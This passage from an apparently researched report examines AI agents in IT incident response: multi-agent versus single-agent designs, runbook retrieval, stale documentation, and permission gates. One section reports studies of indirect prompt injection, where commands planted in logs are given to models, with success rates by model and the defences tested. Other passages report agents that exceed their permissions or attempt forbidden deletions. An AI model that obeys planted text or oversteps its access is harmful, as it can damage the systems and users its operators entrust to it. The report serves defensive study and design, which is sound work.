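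The kinds of failure depend on whether the agents work for the same party. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different parties and each hold private information. It finds no equivalent of repeated steps or lost conversation history among these agents, because those failures require a shared process. Other failures appear only when the agents serve separate parties. An online shop whose agent negotiates with its cloud provider's agent should therefore expect different problems from one that runs both agents itself.

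### Wrong routing and lost context

A system with specialised agents can send a request to the wrong one. If MOYA's selector sent a question about a slow checkout to the agent that reports costs, the manager might get an accurate answer about spending and nothing about the fault. Parthasarathy and colleagues expect routing to become less precise as they add agents, a version of the problem that made them abandon the RAG pipeline. Clear boundaries between agents help, but incidents often cross them. Malik, whose intake agent has a job similar to the selector's, acknowledges that faults involving both networking and computing still need coordination between separate systems.

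Even the right agent may lack information that another agent has. LegalZoom found that an agent limited to one code repository would confidently repair the service it could see when the fault was in another. Missing context, not a weak model, caused every wrong fix that LegalZoom traced. The company now gives the agent live monitoring data, recent deployments and a map of the dependencies between its services.

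Information also disappears when one agent summarises its work for the next. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* explains this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Suppose X is the evidence, M is the message one agent writes about it, and Y is the conclusion another agent draws from M alone. Then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The conclusion can't contain more information about the evidence than the message did. If an agent reports "the database looks healthy" and leaves out a brief rise in waiting connections at 14:02, no amount of reasoning will recover it from that sentence.

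The limit applies only if the receiving agent relies on the message. An agent that can query the database itself may find the rise, so LaunchDarkly's validator is right to check the original alert as well as the plan.

Putting everything in one context also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues note that models often overlook information in the middle of a long input, and Somarouthu says that long investigations run out of context before anything else stops them. Bai and colleagues report that the AOI system compresses its operational context by 72.4% while keeping 92.8% of the diagnostic information. That loss is acceptable for most incidents, but not if the missing 7.2% included the 14:02 rise.

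### Duplicated work and conflicting changes

Even a single agent can duplicate or contradict its own work when it runs several times. LegalZoom's incident agent once opened four pull requests (proposed code changes) for one outage because each restart or repeated trigger began a new investigation without any information from the earlier ones. The investigations also posted different conclusions.

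The company made the agent search for earlier work and for open pull requests before starting, told it not to duplicate them, and blocked simultaneous runs within the same process. These measures would prevent most repeats. But if two copies of the program started on different machines at the same moment, both could find nothing and do the same work.

The Kiro team closed a similar gap with its escalation tracker. The dispatcher opens a session for every ticket, so if one fault raises ten tickets, ten agents can investigate it, and all ten may try to report it to the team responsible. The tracker uses a conditional write, which succeeds only if a stated condition holds, presumably that no other agent has already recorded the escalation. Checking and recording happen as one operation, so only one agent can succeed, and the ten agents file what Somarouthu calls "just one upstream ticket, not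 ten".

Reliable messaging can cause duplicates. In Malik's system, a sender that gets no acknowledgement may send the same message again, even if the first copy arrived. Setting a region's share of traffic to 40% twice has the same effect as setting it once, but repeating an instruction to move another 10% of traffic moves 20% in total. Each tool therefore declares whether repeating a call gives the same result.

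Conflicting changes are more dangerous than duplicates because each can look correct by itself. Suppose one agent is handling a slow checkout in Europe and another is handling one in America. Each sees spare capacity in the other region and shifts traffic there, so both regions receive extra load. Locking the devices each agent changes might not prevent this, since the agents could be changing different devices. Malik's system also checks whether other operations in progress would make a change more harmful, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google's gateway checks for concurrent actions before it executes a change. A gate can do this only if every agent's changes pass through it.

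### How errors pass from one agent to the next

Suppose a diagnosis goes through five handoffs and each is correct 95% of the time. If errors are independent, and one error spoils the result, the chance of a correct result is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Now add a checker at every handoff that catches and repairs four in five errors. The error rate at each handoff falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a correct result rises to

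0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses the same assumptions for agents that work in parallel and report to a central hub. If the hub detects a fraction d of errors and repairs all the errors it detects, the chance of success with n subtasks and an error rate of p is (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

The calculation assumes that an error at one handoff doesn't make errors at others more likely, that the checker is equally likely to catch any error, and that it never changes a correct result to a wrong one. Real checkers are unlikely to meet all of these conditions.

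| Assumption about the checker | Correct at each handoff | Correct end to end |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95% | 77% |
| Repairs four in five errors | 99% | 95% |
| As above, but half of all errors always fool it | 97% | 86% |
| Repairs four in five errors, but spoils 2% of correct results | 97.1% | 86% |

The same misleading data can fool both the worker and the checker. In Palcuie's lost-cache outages, for example, a second agent that reads only the same graph as the first will probably repeat its misdiagnosis. For AI-written code, Google requires a stronger form of companies' usual separation of duties, in which the agent that writes the code is isolated from the one that defines the tests. The Kiro team's council uses models from three companies, and these models are less likely to make the same errors than one model called repeatedly.

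There is also evidence that checkers can spoil correct work. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) followed 371 school mathematics problems through a system in which several agents discuss an answer. The discussion turned 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and corrected only six wrong first answers.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in case studies where agents estimated probabilities. It attributes the first to a chain in which later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance, and so gave a confident answer based on very little. In the second, agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. It seems safer to ask models separately and investigate when they disagree, as the Kiro team does, than to ask them to reach agreement.

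In principle, a single check at the end that repairs four in five wrong results gives the same success rate as five checks along the way, about 95%. But an operations agent may have already changed the live system by then, so at least one check should come before the first write action.

### Comparing one agent with several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the broadest controlled comparisons, with 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They kept the tools and instructions the same and matched the total number of steps, so that a team of agents couldn't win simply by doing more work. These are the average success rates for one agent and for a team under an orchestrator:

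| Task | One agent | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% |
| Command-line tasks, including system administration | 34% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% |
| Common business tasks | 63% | 62% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% |

Financial analysis is well suited to division among agents because they can study company filings, news and operations separately. Crafting an object in Minecraft is poorly suited to it. A single agent completed the task by looking up the recipe and placing the materials, while a team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check an inventory that everyone could already see.

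The orchestrator made results worse on the command-line tasks, which are the closest to operations work. Agents working separately scored 35% on these tasks, about the same as a single agent. This evidence is limited because each combination covered only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If that holds, extra agents will help with fewer tasks as models improve. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, though. On the business tasks, a single agent scored 63% and a team without an orchestrator scored 66%. On the command-line tasks, adding an orchestrator made results worse even though a single agent scored only 34%.

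The study reports that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in final failure rates. Teams' final failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Fu and colleagues compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1, on ten sets of problems in reasoning, coding and similar skills. The single agent answered 76.7% correctly. One design did better, at 79.7%, and the other five scored between 67.9% and 74.9%. The design that used the most tokens used 4.3 times as many as the single agent and scored lower.

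The ranking changed on GAIA, a test that requires searching, reading files and using tools over many steps. A multi-agent design that scored well below the single agent on the ten sets scored highest on GAIA, with 46.7% against the single agent's 37.6%, and used fewer tokens. Fu and colleagues ran this test only once, but GAIA tasks resemble an investigation more closely than mathematics problems do, so the result is a reason not to dismiss multi-agent systems for operations.

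Part of the apparent advantage of teams in other studies may come from extra computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require linking several facts. Across three model families, the single agent consistently matched or beat the teams.

By contrast, *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) found that a multi-agent system far outperformed a single agent. Across 348 trials, Drammeh judged 100% of the multi-agent system's recommendations to be actionable, compared with 1.7% of the single agent's. Both took about 40 seconds. The single agent was probably a weak baseline, because no other comparison here shows a gap nearly this large and single agents already produce specific repair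 plans at several companies. The result is therefore poor evidence that incident response needs several agents.

### When one agent is the better design

A single agent is usually better when each step depends on the last and the evidence fits in its context. The slow checkout may be such a case. An agent can find the 14:00 release, compare the two versions and propose a rollback in three or four tool calls. Splitting those calls among three agents would add handoffs without letting any of them start sooner.

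Several agents make more sense when there are many independent places to look. If the checkout depends on forty services in six regions, investigating them in parallel saves time. The controlled comparisons measured accuracy and token use but not outage length, so their results reflect little of this advantage. A company can get most of the benefit by having read-only agents investigate in parallel and report to one lead agent, with links to the raw data so the lead can check their summaries. Only the lead should propose changes, which avoids most conflicts within an incident.

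Separate permissions and independent checks are also good reasons to divide the work, even when they don't improve accuracy. Neither necessarily requires another language model, since one ordinary program can hold the write credentials and another can confirm that response times fell after a rollback.

A team unsure whether to divide work among agents can replay its past incidents through a single-agent and a multi-agent design, using the same model, tools and token budget, and compare success rates and times to a correct diagnosis. If the single agent does as well, the team should keep it, because it has fewer prompts to maintain and leaves one record to read when something goes wrong.

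## How agents retrieve runbooks, past incidents and live data

Whether one agent or several investigate the slow checkout, they have to search documents, such as runbooks and reviews of past incidents, and query the live system for its current state. These two operations fail in different ways.

### Documents, summaries and live queries

MOYA's Static Agent is a typical document retriever. It answers questions from MontyCloud's documentation and operational guidelines in five steps:

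1. A program splits each document into chunks, which are short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The program stores the vectors in a database that can find close matches quickly.
4. When a question arrives, the agent finds the stored passages that are closest to it.
5. A language model receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer.

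The first three steps happen before anyone asks anything, so a correction to a document has no effect until the program has processed it again. The usual measure of closeness in the fourth step is cosine similarity,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, though real vectors often have more than a thousand numbers. The score measures only how alike two texts are. A passage gets the same score whether its content is current or three years out of date.

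MOYA's Summary Agent summarises data too large for one model call, such as a month of records from all the cloud services behind an application. It splits the data into pieces that fit, has a model summarise each piece, and then has it write a "summary of summaries". Suppose the online shop's records come to two million tokens (the units in which models read text) and each call can take 150,000. The first round needs 14 calls. If each call produces a 1,000-token summary, the second round reads only 14,000 tokens.

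The agent stores the final summary and refreshes it regularly. When a manager asks what changed last month, the agent passes the stored summary to the model with the question, so the manager doesn't wait for fifteen calls. Parthasarathy and colleagues run the first-round calls in parallel, which lets them refresh the summaries more often. This design suits a monthly overview much better than an incident, because a summary from 13:00 can't include the 14:00 release and each round can lose details, as handoffs between agents do.

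Models can also invent numbers, such as a count of running servers. Parthasarathy and colleagues check important figures against other data but warn that these checks may miss some errors. Having a query compute the count is safer.

In MOYA, other agents request current data from the relevant service when a user asks for it. An operations agent investigating an incident requests logs and metrics in the same way. This data is current but can still be incomplete. Bilal and colleagues point out that different faults can produce nearly the same pattern in metrics, and that traces usually cover only a sample of requests.

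In an investigation by Amazon's Kiro team, an alarm on a new model looked like a shortage of capacity across the whole model. The agent queried live data, matched every error to its routing record by request ID, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers, while the others had none. Searching old documents could not have produced that figure, because nobody had written it down. According to Somarouthu, the finding led to a hidden bug in another system.

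*Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG, and the MCP* (Papapanagiotou, 2025), from another Amazon team, describes one channel that gives the model live logs, configurations and tickets, and a separate semantic search over past incidents, dashboards and playbooks.

### Why similar incidents can mislead

The company incident.io, which sells incident management software, began with similarity search. Liddle (2024), in *Finding relationships in your data with embeddings*, explains how it made a vector for each incident and looked for earlier incidents with vectors close to it. The company wanted to imitate an experienced colleague who joins late and immediately recognises last week's problem. One of the closest matches was between two incidents, six months apart, in which the same employee got locked in a meeting room.

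Production faults are harder to match because the same symptoms can have different causes. The shop might have two past incidents described as "checkout slow after release", one caused by a faulty release and fixed by a rollback, the other caused by a sale that began the same hour and fixed by adding servers. Their vectors would be nearly identical. The report of the past incident with the same cause as today's may describe a database that ran out of connections and never mention the checkout.

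Embeddings also handle exact identifiers poorly. An embedding model represents "version 2.7" and "version 2.8" almost identically, but an engineer has to tell them apart to know what to roll back. Liddle recommends removing timestamps and unique IDs from text before embedding it, because they never match and only make related incidents look less similar. That is sensible for finding similar incidents, but vector search then can't find one particular request, so the agent needs an ordinary exact search for that.

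When an incident opens, its record may contain only a short name and an error message. Liddle found that searching then would probably turn up nothing useful and might mislead people, but waiting for a full description could mean searching after the incident was over. The company chose to wait for an update and a few messages before searching.

Similarity search returns the nearest match even when no document is relevant. In one incident at Amazon, a rogue internal library caused a fault that no document covered. The agent retrieved a loosely related runbook about dependency problems, which didn't help. A minimum similarity score, which incident.io used, removes some of these matches, but it can't remove a passage that is worded like the query and wrong for the case.

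### Tags, reranking and an index of playbooks

Since then, incident.io has relied much less on vectors. Lawrence Jones, its founding engineer, described the newer design in an episode of *Adventures in DevOps* (2025, Spreaker transcript). When a developer proposes a code change, a model reads it and tags it with keywords, which the company stores in its ordinary database. Jones says the tags proved easier to use and more consistent than embeddings.

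At the start of an investigation, the system searches for past incidents separately by alert type, affected system and symptom, then combines the results. A language model then reranks them by reading the candidates and picking the most relevant. ZenML's *AI-Powered Incident Response System with Multi-Agent Investigation* (2025) gives an example in which the model picks the best three from each batch of 25, then the best five from all the batch winners. Batching keeps each model call small, but if the five best candidates were all in one batch, two of them would be lost.

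Jones says the whole search takes about a minute. Engineers can also find out why a search failed. If it misses the code change that caused an outage, they can look at the tags and see that a keyword is missing, which they couldn't do with a vector of 1,536 numbers. The show notes to Product Talk's *When AI Becomes Your SRE* conclude that tagging and reranking often beat complex vector systems. This is based on the company's experience with its own product, not a controlled comparison, but the reasons it gives would apply to most operations teams.

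Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a similar two-stage design that the company used earlier. The first stage used code ownership and the connections between running systems to cut thousands of recent changes to a few hundred. A language model then ranked those and returned five.

The Kiro team's agent finds playbooks through an index instead of a search. It has 107 playbooks, each a text file for one situation, and normally keeps only their index in its context. When a ticket matches an entry, the agent reads that playbook in full. If each playbook were 3,000 tokens long, loading all of them would take 321,000 tokens, compared with perhaps 6,000 for the index and one playbook. Somarouthu says that putting every runbook in the prompt stops working at about the tenth runbook. The agent can also search a separate archive of hundreds of past investigations.

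An index works only if its entries distinguish the situations clearly. If "checkout slow" and "checkout slow during a sale" are separate playbooks, the agent has to know about the sale before it can choose. However, reading the whole playbook avoids a problem that can occur when documents are split into chunks, where the agent retrieves the instruction to restart a process without the warning two paragraphs earlier.

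According to SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026), the incident-management company iLert keeps its agent's memory as plain text, also avoiding a vector database. The agent searches this text as it investigates.

Retrieval can be even simpler for alarms that someone anticipated. One Amazon team requires every automated alarm to link to its own page of instructions. The link prevents an agent from retrieving the instructions for a similar incident by mistake, although the page can be out of date.

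### Which sources can justify a change

Bilal and colleagues divide operational information into three classes by how far an agent should trust it.

| Class | Examples | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Policies written as code, signed configuration baselines, ownership records | The live system drifts away from it |
| Advisory | Runbooks, tickets, postmortems | Steps go stale; authors omit details or write with hindsight |
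| Untrusted | Chat logs, outside documents, log text that users can influence | Anyone may have written it, for any purpose |

Live telemetry varies in reliability. A response time measured by the shop's own monitoring is fairly trustworthy, but a log line may include text that a customer typed.

Under one proposed rule, untrusted text can suggest a hypothesis but must not lead to a write action without independent checks. When considering a write action, the agent should also prefer recent and authoritative sources. A runbook deserves more trust than a chat message because someone who knew the system wrote it, but its instructions still depend on how the system worked when it was written.

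Suppose the agent investigating the slow checkout finds a runbook that an engineer last edited fourteen months ago. It covers slow pages caused by a shortage of database connections, and its remedy is to raise the checkout's limit from 200 to 500. The agent treats the shortage as a hypothesis and queries the live metrics. They show 198 of the 200 connections in use, so the runbook was useful despite its age because it led the agent to the right measurement.

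The remedy, a limit of 500 connections, would be a mistake because six months ago the company moved to a database that accepts only 300 in total, which the checkout shares with the payment service. The checkout could take all 300, and shoppers who had been waiting three seconds for a page would be unable to pay. The current database configuration, which is authoritative, shows the new maximum. The agent also finds that servers still running version 2.7 use few connections, so version 2.8 is probably holding each one too long. It proposes a rollback and cites the live comparison as evidence.

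If the agent had proposed the higher limit instead, an approval gate might not have stopped it, because the engineer would have seen real evidence of a shortage next to a link to the company's own runbook.

Amazon says that one of several outages on its retail site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By Amazon's account, then, having a person between the tool and the live system did not stop the bad advice from getting through. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over how much AI contributed to the outages. The Financial Times had seen an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and a later version that omitted them. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and blamed its own systems for letting an engineer's error spread too far.

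One stale page can also affect many incidents. At Kiro, an out-of-date line in a reference document spread into several tickets before a person noticed. Whenever a session goes wrong, the team now looks for the document that misled the agent and corrects it.

Bilal and colleagues want retrieval systems to record each document's source, trust level and period of validity, and whether newer evidence exists. Comparing a document's last edit with the last change to the components it describes would be a better test of validity than age alone. A page may stay correct for years if nobody changes the service, or become wrong within days if the database moves. In the checkout example, this comparison would have flagged the runbook as soon as the company replaced the database.

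### Amazon's study of a runbook assistant

Amazon also has some of the most detailed evidence on whether an agent can help keep runbooks up to date. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) reports on 17 weeks of live use of an assistant by the eight engineers who ran an online data-reporting service.

In the eight-week first phase, the agent read each new ticket, searched the runbooks and design documents, and could then examine logs. It posted its assessment as a comment, and the engineers made all the decisions. The comment typically appeared within 36 seconds, at an average cost of 1.2 cents per incident.

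The second phase lasted nine weeks and added a review. When a ticket closed, an agent compared the first assessment with what the engineers had done. It treated the difference as a gap in the runbooks and suggested edits to fill it.

The study reports no measurements from before the agent arrived, so it can't show how the agent changed resolution times. It allows only a comparison between the two phases. These totals and averages come from adding up its weekly figures:

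| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm tickets | 68 | 135 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm ticket | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Customer tickets | 9 | 20 |
| Average time to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
| Runbook edits | 28 | 21 |
| Runbook edits per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |

Resolution times rose slightly overall, although D'Antonio and Xie conclude that the team resolved incidents faster. They base this on the first phase, when the weekly average resolution time for alarms fell from 12.9 days in week three to under one day in week eight. But week three was exceptional and accounted for half of all the time alarm tickets spent open in that phase. In the second phase, the weekly average rose from about one day in week six to almost nine in week seven.

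This doesn't mean the agent slowed anyone down, since the team had twice as many tickets in the second phase and a few long ones can dominate an average. A ticket can also stay open for days for reasons unrelated to diagnosis. D'Antonio and Xie say they wish they had measured the time to diagnosis.

Surprisingly, engineers made fewer edits to the documentation after the agent began suggesting them, both in total and per ticket. (The paper's discussion gives 28 edits for the whole study, but the weekly counts add up to 28 in the first phase alone and 49 overall.) D'Antonio and Xie observe that engineers wrote less documentation in busy weeks, and conclude that suggestions can't replace a policy that requires or rewards updates. The engineers may also have filled the most obvious gaps in the first phase, when the documentation grew by about 14,000 words, compared with about 6,000 in the second.

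People still had to fill the gaps. Engineers turned the agent's suggestions into proposed changes, which went through the team's normal code review. In one case, the agent copied a step from another service's runbook that checked a log file the service didn't have, and a reviewer rejected it. After the incident with the rogue library, the engineer who had solved it by intuition wrote a new runbook. The agent could not have written it because it had nothing to work from.

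The engineers liked the assistant and wanted to keep it, and team leads said it simplified a neglected chore. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent can make runbooks easier to maintain, but very weak evidence that this shortens incidents.

### When an agent stores bad lessons

D'Antonio and Xie also recommend against giving an agent direct access to its own earlier feedback. If the agent retrieves a mistake it wrote earlier, it can treat that mistake as evidence for a bad solution.

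The Kiro team had a related problem. Its system stores each correction an engineer makes and loads it into every later session, so that engineers don't have to repeat it. But the program that captured these lessons accepted whatever text was waiting when a session ended. Interrupted sessions therefore saved raw ticket comments as lessons, and later sessions treated them as operational knowledge. In the shop's case, a comment such as "restarted the checkout, seems fine now" could lead later sessions to restart the checkout again, even if the original slowdown had ended by itself.

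The team now checks that each entry has the required structure before storing it, and removes bad entries every night. The check should stop raw comments, but it can't detect a well-formed lesson that is false, so someone still has to judge the content. The team is more cautious with new playbooks, which the agent drafts and engineers review.

### Misleading text in logs and tickets

People sometimes put false information into operational data on purpose. Logs and tickets often contain text written by customers or other outsiders, so someone can plant text there that looks like an instruction or a diagnosis. An agent may act on it, because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and can confuse the two. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

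Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, measured how often this works. The study gave eight models cloud records containing 32 planted commands and tested each command five times. The test system intercepted every command, so nothing ran. The figures are the share of trials in which the first dangerous command a model issued was exactly the planted one, for five of the eight models:

| Model | Told to investigate and fix | Told only to report |
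|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

All of these models now have successors, so the pattern matters more than the individual figures. Telling the agent to only report its findings almost eliminated the problem for every model except Llama.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the planted text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command, but in 19% it ran a different command that the study classed as dangerous. It ran no such commands when the records were harmless, which suggests that the planted text still influenced it.

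Llama, by contrast, issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless records. Some of these records described incidents that engineers had already resolved and included the repair steps. A model that repeats last month's repair because it appears in a log can cause damage without an attacker. It would probably also follow the checkout's stale runbook.

Microsoft's filter for detecting attacks in incoming text caught one of the 32 planted commands and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text outside a log. According to Shah, the surrounding timestamps and service names make the planted text look routine.

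Other defences reduce the risk by varying amounts. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of language models that help security teams read logs, found that planted text succeeded 26.6% of the time on average with a basic prompt. This fell to 13.2% when a program cleaned the logs first and to 11.8% under the strongest defence. When the task was to recommend a response, success meant the model advised doing nothing about a confirmed attack. In summaries, the model might leave the attack out, and a person who reads only the summary cannot tell.

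*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from infrastructure operations. Planted telemetry had led agents to compromise their own clusters, and cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance. A cleaner of this kind might pass on the time, service and error code of each event but withhold free text from outsiders. It wouldn't have to recognise attacks, which the filters in Shah's test failed to do. However, the withheld text sometimes contains the clue an engineer needs.

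Even with read-only access, a misled agent can give an engineer a false diagnosis. Bilal and colleagues recommend checking telemetry against other sources and refusing to act when the evidence is too weak. For example, if the agent reads in a log message that a corrupt database caused the slow checkout, it should look for signs of corruption in the database's own measurements before repeating the claim.

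## Checking, limiting and undoing an agent's changes

An outdated runbook or a planted log line can lead an agent to propose a harmful change, and the engineer who reviews the proposal may approve it. Ordinary software outside the agent can still block the change, limit how far it spreads or reverse it.

### Identity and permissions

Google forbids engineers from running the agents they build under their own logins. Although this is the easiest way to give an agent access to production, a single bad prompt could then take down services worldwide. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require each agent to have its own identity and to get only the permissions it needs, when it needs them. A separate identity also lets Google reserve some actions for people and tell from the logs whether an agent or a person acted. If the online shop's agent shared an engineer's login, nobody could tell which of them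 had restarted the checkout.

In security engineering, the principle of least privilege means that nobody gets more access than the task requires. The shop's agent needs to read metrics from the checkout, the payment service and the database, but only needs to change the checkout. A program outside the model has to enforce that limit, because agents often exceed their instructions. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which coding agents given vague operations instructions overstepped a boundary in 56% to 68% of runs.

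*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege inside a multi-agent system. The system has four agents that respond to faults in Kubernetes, and only two of them can issue write commands. A filter inspects each command. It blocks the deletion of a namespace, which in Kubernetes can hold an entire application. It also rejects several commands joined into one, because a program can check single commands far more easily than every script a model might write. The filter also prevents commands from hanging, for example while waiting for typed input that never comes. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, 10.5% of their commands would have hung without the filter.

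Blocked attempts are worth counting. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for operations agents, measures the risk of an agent's interventions as

Risk = (n_out + n_forb) / (n_exec + n_forb),

where n_exec is the number of changes the agent executed, n_out is how many of its actions went beyond the part of the system the incident affected, and n_forb is the number of forbidden operations it attempted. An agent that executes 38 changes, two of them out of scope, and also attempts two forbidden deletions has a risk of 4/40, or 10%. The deletions did no harm, but they show what the agent might do if someone gave it too much access.

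### Checking the proposed change

An agent with permission to change the checkout can still make a change that is unsafe at that moment. To check whether a particular change is safe, Bilal and colleagues suggest invariants that a service should still satisfy after the change. The limits in the last column are invented for the shop.

| Invariant | Condition after the change | Example for the checkout |
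|---|---|---|
| Response time | Pr(L_p99 ≤ L_max) ≥ 1 − ε | A 95% chance that 99 in 100 pages load within one second |
| Error budget | B_err ≥ B_min | At least one minute of this month's permitted downtime remains |
| Blast radius | U_affected ≤ β_max | The change affects at most 5,000 shoppers |
| Dependencies | Critical services stay reachable | The checkout can still reach payments and the database |

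A program can check the dependencies using a map of the system. The response-time condition is much harder to check because it requires a forecast of how a faulty service will react to a change. Bilal and colleagues therefore prefer fixed limits where a company has them. They present the conditions as examples rather than a description of what existing systems check.

The error-budget condition could also prolong an outage. If the outage has already used up the month's permitted downtime, no action can satisfy the condition, so the gate would block even a rollback that would end the outage. A better rule would compare the expected results of acting and of doing nothing.

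In a dry run, Kubernetes processes the agent's command as usual and returns the result, but doesn't save it. This can reveal a malformed command, a missing component or a change that affects more than the agent intended. In STRATUS, the agent sees the simulated result and can then run, adjust or cancel the command. But a dry run of the checkout rollback would show only that the version number changes from 2.8 to 2.7. Kubernetes doesn't start the old version or send it any shoppers' requests, so the dry run can't show whether pages would load faster.

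### Budgets, stopping rules and the gated loop

An agent that passes every check can still do harm by carrying on for too long. Bilal and colleagues give each run four budgets,

B = (B_tool, B_tok, B_time, B_risk),

which cap tool calls, the amount of text the model processes, elapsed time, and the risk of a change that breaks a policy or an invariant. The agent must also stop when required evidence is missing, a gate fails, observations keep contradicting each other, or the next step would exceed its autonomy level.

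Google adds rate limits and circuit breakers, which cut an agent off when it acts too often or uses too many resources. A limit for each agent is not always enough. If ten agents may each restart two of the shop's 50 checkout processes in ten minutes, together they can restart 20. The tool that performs restarts should therefore limit total restarts across all callers.

Bilal and colleagues combine these controls in a loop. In simplified form, it repeats the following steps until it resolves the incident:

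1. If a stopping rule applies, escalate to a person or roll back, and hand over the evidence.
2. Otherwise, have the agent write a plan. If the plan violates company policy, escalate.
3. Take the next tool call in the plan. If the agent's autonomy level doesn't include that tool, refuse the call and escalate.
4. Update the budgets. If the run has exceeded one, stop and escalate.
5. If the call is a write action, send it through the gate. If it fails, reject it, suggest safer alternatives and escalate.
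6. Execute the call, record the result and revise the hypotheses. Return to step 3, or to step 1 when the plan is finished.

They propose this loop as a standard for designers and did not test it. It doesn't cover simultaneous changes, repeated calls or actions that only partly succeed, so anyone implementing it would have to decide how to handle them.

Bilal and colleagues point out that the loop can also run forever if the agent keeps writing empty plans, because these contain no tool calls to count against a budget. A limit on the number of plans would prevent this.

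Another weakness is that the loop applies its general stopping rules only between plans. If a plan for the checkout has five steps and the result of step two contradicts the diagnosis, the remaining steps still run unless a budget or gate stops them. It seems safer to apply the stopping rules before every write action, or to allow only one write action in each plan.

In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) built and tested a similar design for Kubernetes. A planner, which can be a language model or an ordinary program, proposes one action from a short list. A separate program checks the action against policies, budgets and approval rules, saves the earlier state where necessary, and changes only the named target. If a rollback trigger fires during the observation period, the program restores the earlier state.

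In ten tests with a faulty release, ARBITER chose a rollback every time. The standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which adds capacity when a service is busy, either made more copies of the faulty version or did nothing. These results are encouraging for incidents like the slow checkout, although the tests used demonstration applications on four machines. ARBITER also considers a release a possible cause only if it came within 240 seconds of the symptom, so it would not have linked the 14:00 release to a checkout slowdown that began ten minutes later.

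### Google's execution gateway

Google runs checks like these in a gateway called Actus, which sits between its agents and production. When AI Operator wants to move traffic away from a region, the request goes through these stages:

1. AI Operator chooses from a list of mitigation tools that Actus has filtered for it, and asks Actus to evaluate the action.
2. Actus fills in the missing parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan.
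3. Actus performs a dry run, confirms that the action addresses an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress.
4. If the agent has asked to act alone but the risk score is high or production is in an unusual state, Actus sends the plan to an engineer for approval.
5. Once the action starts, Actus keeps querying the infrastructure to find out whether it succeeded.

The open-incident check stops an agent from making changes when nothing is wrong. It would give little protection if the agent could open an incident itself, so a company copying the design should not give the same agent permission both to open incidents and to make changes.

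Checking for concurrent actions also prevents agents from making changes that are safe individually but harmful together. Suppose a region can handle 10,000 requests per minute and currently receives 6,000. Two agents each plan to send it another 3,000. Either plan alone would bring the load to 9,000, but both together would bring it to 12,000.

Google also requires the tools beneath the gateway to be unable to take down production by themselves, whether a person or an agent calls them. For example, its software checks that the destination has capacity and applies a global rate limit before moving traffic.

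Engineers can also press what Google calls a "Red Button", which can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' permission to act without approval. This would be valuable if several agents were making an outage worse. However, pausing an action does not undo it. If the pause comes when an agent has moved half of the traffic from one region to another, both regions stay in a state nobody planned, and an engineer has to decide whether to finish the shift or reverse it.

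Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figures for how often Actus blocks a harmful action or lets one through. Their account is good evidence that a large company can put such a gateway into service, but it doesn't show how much harm the gateway prevents.

### What a passed check leaves open

A sound check never passes an action that, according to its model of the system, breaks one of its rules. Bilal and colleagues list four reasons an action that passes can still be wrong: the model omits something, the evidence is stale, the checker has a defect, or the system doesn't carry out the action as instructed.

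A check can approve a harmful change if its model of the system is incomplete. Suppose a region's web servers can handle 10,000 requests per minute and currently receive 6,000. An agent proposes to send the region another 3,000, and the check approves the change because 9,000 is within the limit. But the check doesn't account for the region's payment database, which can handle only 8,000 requests per minute, so payments fail.

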